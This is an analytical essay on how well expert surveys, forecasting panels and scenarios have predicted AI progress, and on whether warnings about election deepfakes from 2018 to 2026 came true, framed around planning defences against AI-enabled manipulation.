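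Even the 2016 baseline depends on how the answers are combined. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each 2016 answer, took the median of the curves' parameters, and got 2059. The original report gave 2049 for the same answers, based on the mean of the curves.

Zhang and colleagues could match the answers of only 49 people who took part in both surveys. This group's forecast for human-level AI moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change could be due to chance. It is therefore hard to know whether individual researchers changed their minds or whether each survey reached different researchers.

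### How good was the 2016 panel?

By the start of 2022, AI had clearly reached two of the milestones from the 2016 survey. The program Pluribus beat leading poker players in July 2019, about two years earlier than the panel had predicted. In March 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human standard on a set of Atari video games, which the panel had not expected until late 2033. Researchers surveyed in 2019, five or six months before the Agent57 announcement, still predicted that this would happen in 2024.

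The panel's forecasts as a whole implied that about four milestones would be complete by then. Two were, and the difference is within the range of chance. Those two dates make the panel's forecasts look too slow because early successes are easier to notice than tasks that fail to arrive on time.

The blogger Scott Alexander also checked the 2016 answers, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). They looked accurate to him until he compared them with the 2022 survey. Researchers in 2022 had six more years of progress to learn from, so if the 2016 answers reflected real foresight, the later ones should have been at least as good. Instead, researchers had grown more cautious shortly before ChatGPT appeared, so some of the 2016 panel's apparent skill was probably luck. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016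 survey and found that 15 had moved later and 3 earlier.

Forecasts for human-level AI followed a similar pattern. AI Impacts defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date by which respondents expected a 50% chance of reaching it was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. It then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 14 months to October 2023. Among respondents asked to name a year, the expected wait for AI to write a bestseller also fell by about six years, the largest drop for any task.

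ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, and researchers seem to have revised their expectations after seeing it. A sudden change in a survey is therefore a weak early warning, because by the time researchers respond, fraudsters can already use the product that changed their minds.

### Two ways of asking

AI Impacts asked all its questions about dates in two versions. Half the respondents named the year by which they saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of success. The rest gave the chance of success within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Logically, both versions measure the same belief.

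In 2023, forecasts of human-level AI depended heavily on the question format. Respondents who had to name years put a 50% chance of it 17 years away, in 2040, while those who had to give probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The gap was present in the raw answers, before curve fitting. According to Adamczewski, the median respondent in the first group saw a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent in the second gave that period a 30% chance and reached 50% only at 40 years.

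Asking for a year instead of probabilities also produced earlier forecasts for retail sales, the occupation in the survey that depends most on persuasion. The median respondent who gave probabilities saw a 50% chance that AI could do the job by 2043. Of those who named a year, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

Grace and colleagues don't know which version of the question gives more accurate forecasts, so their date of 2047 gives both equal weight. Asking about jobs instead of tasks changes the date even more. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116.

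Suppose a government needs five years to build a new system for proving identity online and wants it ready before some manipulation capability arrives. Answers to one survey question put that arrival in 2040, and answers to the other put it in 2057.

| Date the planner trusts | Work begins | If the capability arrives in 2040 | If it arrives in 2057 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 2035 | Ready on time | Ready 17 years early |
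| 2057 | 2052 | Five years without protection, even if work starts on arrival | Ready on time |

If planners rely on the later date and the capabilities arrive sooner, they are no better off than if they had no forecast. Planners who rely on the earlier date when the capabilities arrive later will have paid for a system that may be obsolete by the time people need it, though a system that also stops ordinary fraud could still be worth building by 2040.

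*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also recommends using AI forecasts to construct scenarios worth preparing for, rather than optimising a plan around a single date. This seems particularly right for surveys, because a change in a question's wording can move the forecast date by more than the time it takes to build a defence.

### The miss on mathematics

One task in the 2023 survey was to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics without further human input, given a list of such problems. The examples included the Millennium Prize problems, which have a million-dollar reward for each. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do this by 2050, 27 years after the survey and the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks. Their 50% date for installing the electrical wiring in a new house was ten years earlier.

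In the December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast had moved to about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the proof is computer-checked. The solution came 21 months after the survey, instead of the roughly 29 years the researchers had expected.

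This error is harder to excuse than a single early arrival, which would not discredit a median forecast. It covers almost the whole forecast period, and Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The respondents also misjudged the order in which abilities would arrive, placing mathematics after nearly everything else. Because the survey asked about feasibility, the true error can only be larger than the one measured from OpenAI's announcement.

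Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters, yet he had given a Millennium Prize solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had assumed a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many of the surveyed researchers may have assumed the same.

It would be a mistake to expect forecasts about manipulation to be as far off as those about mathematics. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so developers can give a model fast, reliable feedback on a huge number of attempts. Feedback on persuasion is slower and noisier because someone has to find out whether a person's mind changed, and clicks and sales are only rough substitutes. Still, the error about mathematics is a good reason not to rely on researchers' judgment about which abilities are decades away. If they say that AI will not be able to run a convincing month-long romance scam by itself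 until 2045, a bank should not wait until the 2040s to prepare.

### Concern about false information

Another part of the 2023 survey covers manipulation directly. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Manipulation of large-scale public opinion ranked second at 79%, ahead of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, at 73%.

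These figures are often useful as evidence of what worries specialists, but they are not forecasts. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents may have considered a scenario likely, or unlikely but disastrous, and the answers do not separate the two. Someone who sees a 5% chance that AI will ruin public debate and someone who is certain it will cause moderate harm could both tick "substantial". The question also has no date apart from the thirty-year limit, and no event would prove either of them wrong. Panels that make repeated, scored forecasts avoid this problem by defining the outcome in advance.

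Almost all of the 350 foreign-policy specialists in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026) thought governments were failing to keep pace with AI. Their agreement is about the present and does not show when any particular threat will arrive.

The 2023 survey came closer to a forecast of persuasive AI with a question about systems in 2043. About 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that at least some of them would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics. A chatbot with that ability could pose as a doctor or a financial adviser. But because the question was only about 2043, the answers don't show whether respondents expected such a chatbot in 2025 or in 2040, which a bank or a medical regulator would need to know.

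## Forecasting panels scored against results

AI Impacts paid its respondents the same amount whether or not their forecasts came true, and many of the dates they gave are still years away. Since late 2024, other projects have asked about events due within a year or two and decided in advance how to settle each question. Enough of those questions have resolved to show the size and direction of the forecasting errors. Nearly all the questions concern general AI progress, but one was about persuasion.

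### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited its readers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 people did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results. About 73% of the forecasters had professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of all the forecasters expected human-level AI by 2030, whereas AI Impacts' respondents had placed it in 2047.

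Survey respondents predicted the best score any AI system would reach by the end of 2025 on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

| Benchmark | Task | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning research (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
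| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because it pooled answers whose errors largely cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, while the median made afterwards was about 10% above it.

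On Cybench the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some forecasters judged the problems hard without checking how fast scores were rising. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because that would invite scrutiny. Anyone who forecasts published results about manipulation has the same difficulty, since a company could build a very persuasive system and not report it.

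Forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, close to the intended 80%. On these one-year forecasts, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

But a one-year forecast leaves little time to prepare defences. A bank that needs 30 months to change its payment checks would have to start long before such a forecast was available.

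### OpenAI's risk ratings

Four more questions concerned the risk ratings in OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework. Forecasters gave the chance that OpenAI would raise each rating during 2025.

| Risk | Change in question | Median probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Happened | 0.1600 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Medium to high | 30% | Happened | 0.4900 |
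| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Happened | 0.1225 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | None |

The Brier score for the three resolved questions is

(0.1600 + 0.4900 + 0.1225) / 3 = 0.2575

or about 0.26. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the median forecast did slightly worse than a coin toss.

Three questions are too few to conclude that the forecasters lacked skill. If OpenAI had not changed its rating for weapons of mass destruction, the same probabilities would have scored 0.12. A forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right could expect to score about 0.23 on these questions, and it would take roughly 150 independent questions of this kind to distinguish that reliably from 0.25. These three were not independent, because one company set all the ratings and a single strong model could raise several of them.

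The forecasters' written explanations are more informative than the score. In them, many forecasters doubted that a model could help an expert devise a truly new weapon. But OpenAI's "high" level also covered models that give meaningful help to people with basic training, and that happened sooner than forecasters expected. Forecasters could easily make a similar mistake about fraud, where a model that helps an unskilled criminal write a passable script may matter more than one that outwits a trained negotiator.

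On persuasion, the survey's median forecast was 40%, while a version of the question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, got 15%. No one can say which was more accurate, because OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 and the survey's organisers voided their question.

The Metaculus version of the question was whether OpenAI would have reported a score of high or above by 31 December 2025. Read literally, it resolves to "no" if OpenAI never publishes such a score, whatever its models can do. On that reading, the 15% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.02 and the 40% forecast gets 0.16. The Metaculus group would look much more skilful, but the result would not show how persuasive the models were.

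When a forecast depends on a company's own category, the forecaster has to predict the company's decisions as well as the technology. OpenAI chose the tests, decided what counted as "high", controlled publication and could drop the category. The question writers could have named a substitute in advance, such as an independent persuasion experiment with a specified design, in case OpenAI changed its framework. Without one, the survey's only manipulation question produced no evidence about the forecasters' accuracy.

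### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project in June 2025 and plans to run it through 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's first three surveys. The panel, known as LEAP, has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The same surveys go to 60 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the American public.

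Each question comes with background figures and the rule that will settle it. For most quantities, panellists give a median and the values they think the result has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below, and they explain their reasoning. The institute rewards accurate forecasts using scoring rules from the same family as Brier's. Experts typically spent 44 minutes on a survey and superforecasters 90, compared with about 15 minutes for the AI Impacts survey.

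Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the experts invited but 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these imbalances, but found that this changed the results little.

LEAP's main advantage over earlier surveys is that it questions the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that this may help separate real changes of mind from noise. Zhang and colleagues could match only 49 people across two surveys, whereas 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first and the eighth LEAP survey. Both times, they rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Over nine months the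 experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A change of sample cannot explain the rise, because the same people answered both surveys.

### The dispute over the scenario question

The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. This was widely quoted as the chance experts gave to rapid progress by 2030, although the question did not ask for that probability.

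Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster may expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and still be 90% sure of the victory. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose a panellist sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best answer to the question is

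0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%

although she believes the chance is 20%. At least one superforecaster admitted to having misread the question, and nobody knows how many others did.

The institute corrected its report but defended the design. It argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, which would make a direct question impossible to score, whereas it can count the panel's votes. titotal accepted that argument and proposed asking for both numbers. This seems right, because planners want to know the chance of the event and researchers need a result to check forecasts against.

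Bouchard also thought that even the slow scenario assumed so much progress that it might have biased answers upward. This criticism has held up less well, because AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems in the slow scenario, yet in September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

### How far off the panel was

The dispute affected one of the 18 questions in the first report. LEAP's clearest errors are on ordinary numerical questions, which require no interpretation.

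| Measure | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by 2030. Public: 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a human expert | By the end of 2026, experts: 3.4 hours. Superforecasters: 3.5 hours. Public: 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
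| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming forecast proved too low almost at once. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then reached 33%, the score the median expert had expected in 2030. According to Todd, the best score by the end of the month was 53%.

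This test has so few problems that it exaggerates the jump. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set had 15 problems and that each leading model had solved one. A forecast of 14% meant about two problems, and 33% meant five. Together, the leading models had already solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by any AI system. The error on FrontierMath is more worrying, because that benchmark has several hundred problems and the score passed the experts' 2030 forecast about four years early.

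The forecasts of task length show how little warning a panel can give. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Before it closed three weeks later, METR, which runs the test, had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already met the public's forecast for the end of the year.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Members of the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but where they differed, they usually expected less progress. The experts' forecasts varied little by profession. Comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists showed a statistically significant difference in 7.8% of cases, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

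An earlier tournament run by the institute gave similar results. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were equally accurate overall and much more accurate than educated members of the public, but both groups underestimated AI progress.

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders predicted for six months ahead took between six and 18 months.

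This ranking is informal, and it favors company leaders because their predictions are loosely worded. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but there is no agreed test for that claim. The order of the other groups may also be changing. By May 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. A group that was too cautious in 2025 will not necessarily stay that way, so a planner cannot simply correct superforecasters' dates by a fixed number of years.

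### Why the forecasts were too slow

Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, also underestimated AI progress. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025. He attributes his early mistakes to two habits of thought.

One was to expect a return to the older trend. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and by early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. Choosing the midpoint was reasonable given the uncertainty, because people who extended the faster trend would have made larger errors if progress had slowed. It becomes a mistake when forecasters keep doing it as evidence for the faster trend builds up.

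The other habit was to treat growth on a logarithmic scale as if it were linear. On a logarithmic scale equal steps are equal multiples, so a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months:

2% → 4% → 8% → 16% → 32%

After two years it is 32%. Someone who saw only the first increase and assumed a steady rise of two points every six months would have expected 10%.

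A score can't keep doubling because it can't exceed 100%, so forecasters often use an S-shaped curve, in which the odds of solving a problem, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow by a constant factor. On this curve, low scores grow almost exponentially, and growth slows near 100%. Forecasting with the curve still involves guesswork. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey argued that SWE-bench Verified had reached the steep part of its curve and would soon be near 90%, but it finished the year at about 81%.

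### A forecast that was too fast

The best-known forecast to err in the other direction is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It describes AI systems automating AI research and reaching superintelligence in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared its figures for 2025 with events and gave each a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's speed and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

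They put the pace of change at about 65% of the scenario's, and in July 2026 they raised it to about 75%. Changes that the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take about 18 months at the first rate and 16 at the second. The errors varied. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.

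Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, and the result depends on their choices of method. Averaging by category gives a pace of 58% to 66%, but across individual predictions the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. One measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, relies on the project's own estimates, which it had since revised.

Whether a forecast was too early or too late matters more to defenders than its exact score. A planner who had used *AI 2027* as a timetable would have had defences ready several months early for each year of warning, while one who had used the LEAP experts' median for FrontierMath would have been about four years late. This strengthens the case for planning on an earlier date than an expert panel's median. It doesn't make aggressive scenarios the right guide in general, because nobody could know in early 2025 which forecasters would turn out to be too fast.

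### Revenue and public concern

Besides benchmarks, which measure what AI can do under test conditions, the AI Digest survey had two questions about AI's effect on the world. Forecasts were too high on one and too low on the other.

Survey respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. This doesn't fully explain the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling even the true figure gives only about $19 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the result, a lower share than on any of the benchmarks.

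They also predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did, up from about 0.4% a year before. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a small round number, but the miss was large enough to affect the rankings. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413 and did especially well on Cybench, where they expected faster progress, and on public concern, which they expected to be lower.

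Together, the two errors make the problem of manipulation worse. Revenue is a rough sign of how many people and companies use AI, so the low forecasts suggest that AI's spread surprised even enthusiasts. If legislators wait for voters to demand action, less public concern than expected means a later start on defences. The polling question sets a high bar for concern, though, because someone can worry a great deal about cloned voices and still name the cost of living as the country's main problem.

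The errors followed a different pattern in an earlier Metaculus tournament analysed by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Forecasters underestimated benchmark results but overestimated other signs of progress, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones. Benchmark forecasts were too low in both cases, while the error on economic measures changed direction. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people forecasting AI have a much better record on technology than on politics or culture. Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, whose technical forecasts held up while most of the political and cultural ones did not. This is discouraging for forecasts of manipulation, because its effects depend heavily on how people and institutions react.

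### Forecasts of cybercrime losses

LEAP's questions most relevant to manipulation have not resolved yet. On one of them, the median expert expected 15% of American adults to use AI for companionship or emotional support at least once a day by 2030, up from 6%, and 30% by 2040. Most such use involves no deception, but a manipulative system could exploit these users' trust.

Another survey, which closed on 10 June 2026, asked panellists to forecast the losses from cyber-enabled crime that victims report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Panellists made one forecast assuming slow AI progress until 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians, which the last column of the table compares with a simple continuation of the recent trend.

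| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | If losses keep doubling every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $26 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $42 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $84 billion |

By 2031, forecast losses are 52% higher under rapid progress. Many respondents expected AI-enabled deception to be a main cause, and mentioned deepfakes, automated selection of victims and personalised messages. Those who forecast high losses thought AI favours attackers because old computer systems and human habits are slow to change.

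Reported losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and had roughly doubled by 2025. If they kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $84 billion in 2031, which is more than the median expert expects even with rapid AI progress. The experts may have good reasons to expect slower growth, such as better controls at banks, but they may also be assuming a return to an older, slower trend, as Todd did with benchmarks. They still gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more under rapid progress.

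The difference between the two columns of forecasts does not measure the harm AI will do. A world with rapid AI progress may differ in other ways, such as having more online commerce, and the totals include crimes that don't involve AI. In 2025 the FBI linked only about 4% of the losses to AI.

This is still a better forecast question than the one about OpenAI's persuasion rating, because the FBI publishes the total every year and no AI company can withdraw it. The scenarios are harder to settle, because someone will have to decide whether progress until 2030 was slow, moderate or rapid. At most one column will meet its condition, and neither will if progress is moderate.

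## Predictions about deepfakes in elections, from 2018 to 2026

People who warned about political deepfakes usually named a specific election, so their warnings are easier to check than most. Almost none of them gave probabilities, but after each election we can still ask whether the technology fell short, whether people chose not to use it, or whether they used it and little changed.

### The 2018 bet

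In June 2018 Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet the technology policy researcher Tim Hwang that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. She would get a Manhattan cocktail if she won. Under the terms, which Political Wire quoted from Wired, machine-learning software had to generate a video of someone doing or saying something they had not, and the video had to receive more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it.

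Crootof appears to have lost the bet, because no known video met its terms in 2018. Meneses's *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) quotes Matt Price of the security company ZeroFox, who said in November 2019 that the company had still not seen a malicious deepfake passed off as genuine. Crootof was wrong about how people would use the technology. Face-swapping software was already common in pornography, but nobody had used it against a campaign with much success.

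Later videos passed the view count but did not clearly meet the other terms. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a video in which a cloned voice made Kamala Harris mock her own candidacy. It drew more than 100 million views, but its creator had labelled it a parody. In 2025 a deepfake of the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, imitated an official announcement. It had over two million views when researchers examined it for DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025), but it was about transport regulations, not an election.

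The bet was still a better forecast than most of the warnings that followed, because it had a deadline and a number. Its weak point was the phrase "before being debunked", because applying it would have required the view count at the moment someone first exposed the video, and platforms do not normally publish that figure.

### Hao Li's two forecasts

In September 2019 Hao Li, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, said that "perfectly real" deepfakes were two to three years away, which meant they would arrive between September 2021 and September 2022. Two days later Li told the broadcaster CNBC that they would take six to twelve months. That moved the forecast to between March and September 2020, just before the US presidential election.

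Which of Li's forecasts was better depends on what counts as fulfilling them. In July 2020 a team at MIT released a film in which a synthetic Richard Nixon announces that the Moon landing has failed. According to Meneses, 49% of people who took a quiz on the film's website believed the altered face was real, and 65% believed the voice was. If one film that fools about half of those quizzed is enough, Li's second forecast was right and the first was at least 14 months too late.

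But skilled people had spent a long time on that film, and the quiz-takers were volunteers. Nils Köbis, Barbora Doležalová and Ivan Soraperra made a more careful comparison in *Fooled twice* (November 2021), showing 210 people a mixture of real and fake clips. Participants judged about 58% correctly, when guessing would give 50%. By that test, the first forecast was right and the second was at least 14 months too early. This is uncertain because the fakes came from a collection that Facebook had built for a detection contest in 2019 and 2020, so people might have done just as badly if tested a year earlier. And 58% is still slightly better than guessing, so neither test shows that deepfakes had become perfect.

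### The 2020 presidential election

Meneses collected warnings about the 2020 election from politicians, academics and security specialists. Senator Marco Rubio compared the power of a realistic fake video with that of aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons. Adam Schiff, who chaired a congressional committee, described a "nightmarish" scenario for the campaign. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney wrote that well-timed deepfakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". In a survey of Americans, 42% thought it very or extremely likely that someone would use deepfakes to mislead voters that year.

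The security firm Nisos disagreed in a report on the illicit market for synthetic media, published about a year before the 2020 election. It did not expect deepfakes to be widely used in disinformation campaigns in the near term, including during the election. Its forecast may have been more accurate because Nisos studied what people bought and sold, while others reasoned from what the software might soon be able to do.

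The 2020 US presidential election passed with hardly any malicious deepfakes. The most-discussed fake video in the months before the vote, which President Trump tweeted, showed Joe Biden sticking out his tongue. AI played a small part in a dossier about the business dealings of Biden's son, generating the portrait of its supposed author, "Martin Aspen", who did not exist. The group RepresentUs made two deepfake adverts, with Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un, to warn Americans about the state of their democracy.

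More effective deceptions did not need AI. In the last two weeks of the campaign, Republican operatives clipped a few seconds from a Biden interview and claimed he was boasting about a "voter fraud organization". Media Manipulation Casebook's *Recontextualized Media* describes how media personalities and administration officials spread the clip even though fact-checkers had quickly debunked the claim.

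Nisos and the worried 42% could both have been literally right. The survey question covered even a single fake that misled some voters, while Nisos was talking about widespread use. The warnings of a decisive deepfake were wrong about how deepfakes would be used, so the election never tested whether they were right about the effect.

Meneses argues that so few deepfakes appeared largely because of the warnings about them. The warnings seemed exaggerated afterwards, but they had pushed Facebook and Twitter to write rules against misleading synthetic media, led California and Texas to pass laws, and made the public more alert. Meneses also thinks the platforms' filters very likely blocked several deepfakes that the public never heard about.

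The results of Facebook's detection contest allow a rough check on that last idea. The winning program missed more than a third of the fakes in the test collection. Suppose the platforms' filters caught two in three, and ten groups each tried to post one deepfake. The chance that the filters would stop all ten is

(2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.017

or less than 2%. This assumes that the attempts were independent and that somebody would have recognised any fake that got through. Neither is certain, but the result suggests that few people tried.

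They may have held back because they feared exposure, in which case the warnings deserve some credit. But Meneses also gives a reason unrelated to the warnings. A good deepfake took money, training data and skill, while selective editing and plain lies were cheap and worked well. Someone who weighed those options would have avoided deepfakes even without warnings from senators.

### The "first AI election" of 2024

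By 2024, cost was a much weaker explanation. PolitiFact noted that this was the first US presidential election in which the public had easy access to AI image, voice and video generators. Sixteen states had passed laws about AI in campaigns. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says 2024 "was supposed to be" the first AI election. Experts had warned of a flood of deepfakes and of fabricated evidence of fraud.

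Some of the predicted threats did occur. In January 2024, a robocall using a clone of Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary, and Russian operators used generative AI in attempts to interfere. But according to the Social Science Research Council, many of the predicted threats did not appear in large volumes.

The available counts are low:

- The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 16 viral AI fakes during the UK general election, and 11 during the European and French elections combined. As Vice reported, it saw almost no evidence that AI had affected the results.
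- Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms.
- Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 political uses of AI from elections around the world. Half were not meant to deceive anyone, and people could have made much of the deceptive content cheaply without AI.

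Each of these counts misses something. Fact-checkers don't see private voice messages, and Meta was reporting on its own platforms. But the counts would have to be enormously wrong for there to have been a flood of deepfakes.

The counts also don't measure votes. The Social Science Research Council concludes that generative AI did not affect the outcomes of US elections. This is probably true of the presidential race, but the low counts are only indirect evidence for it.

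Few people had predicted some of the most striking uses of deepfakes, because the politicians shown were on the same side as the people who made them. In Indonesia, the party Golkar released a deepfake of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. Michigan Public (2024) adds that Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, soon won the presidency. This is weak evidence that the video helped him, since he already had a large party coalition and plenty of ordinary advertising.

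A few sceptics had again been right in advance. In October 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* similarly argues that voters already receive more political messages than they can absorb, so a fake has to compete with all of them for attention. A fake could matter more where little other information circulates, but even there it is unclear why it would do better than genuine material.

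Campaigns also held back from using AI in 2024 because they feared a backlash, according to a November 2025 study cited by PolitiFact. An experiment covered by Marketplace (2024) suggests that the fear was reasonable, since a label disclosing AI could hurt the candidate who ran the ad. If this fear was what restrained campaigns, the restraint would last only until enough of their rivals stopped worrying about a backlash.

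### The 2026 midterms

Many campaigns had stopped caring by 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks American political advertising, published a running count of the AI-generated ads it found.

| Date of count | Ads found | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 2024 election cycle | Not given | Under $50,000 |
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
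| 11 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million |

After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, and that 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. The multiple is large mainly because the 2024 total was tiny. AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, had projected about $10.8 billion of political ad spending for the 2026 cycle, and $187 million is less than 2% of that.

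For *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), Wesleyan Media Project researchers counted AI ads by searching for AI disclaimers, following news reports about AI ads, and having staff look for AI imagery on television and online. They used AdImpact's estimate of the spending on each ad. The researchers call the result an undercount. In the project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, co-director Michael Franz says they catch obvious deepfakes, such as one of a Republican candidate in Maine holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back, but miss subtler uses of AI.

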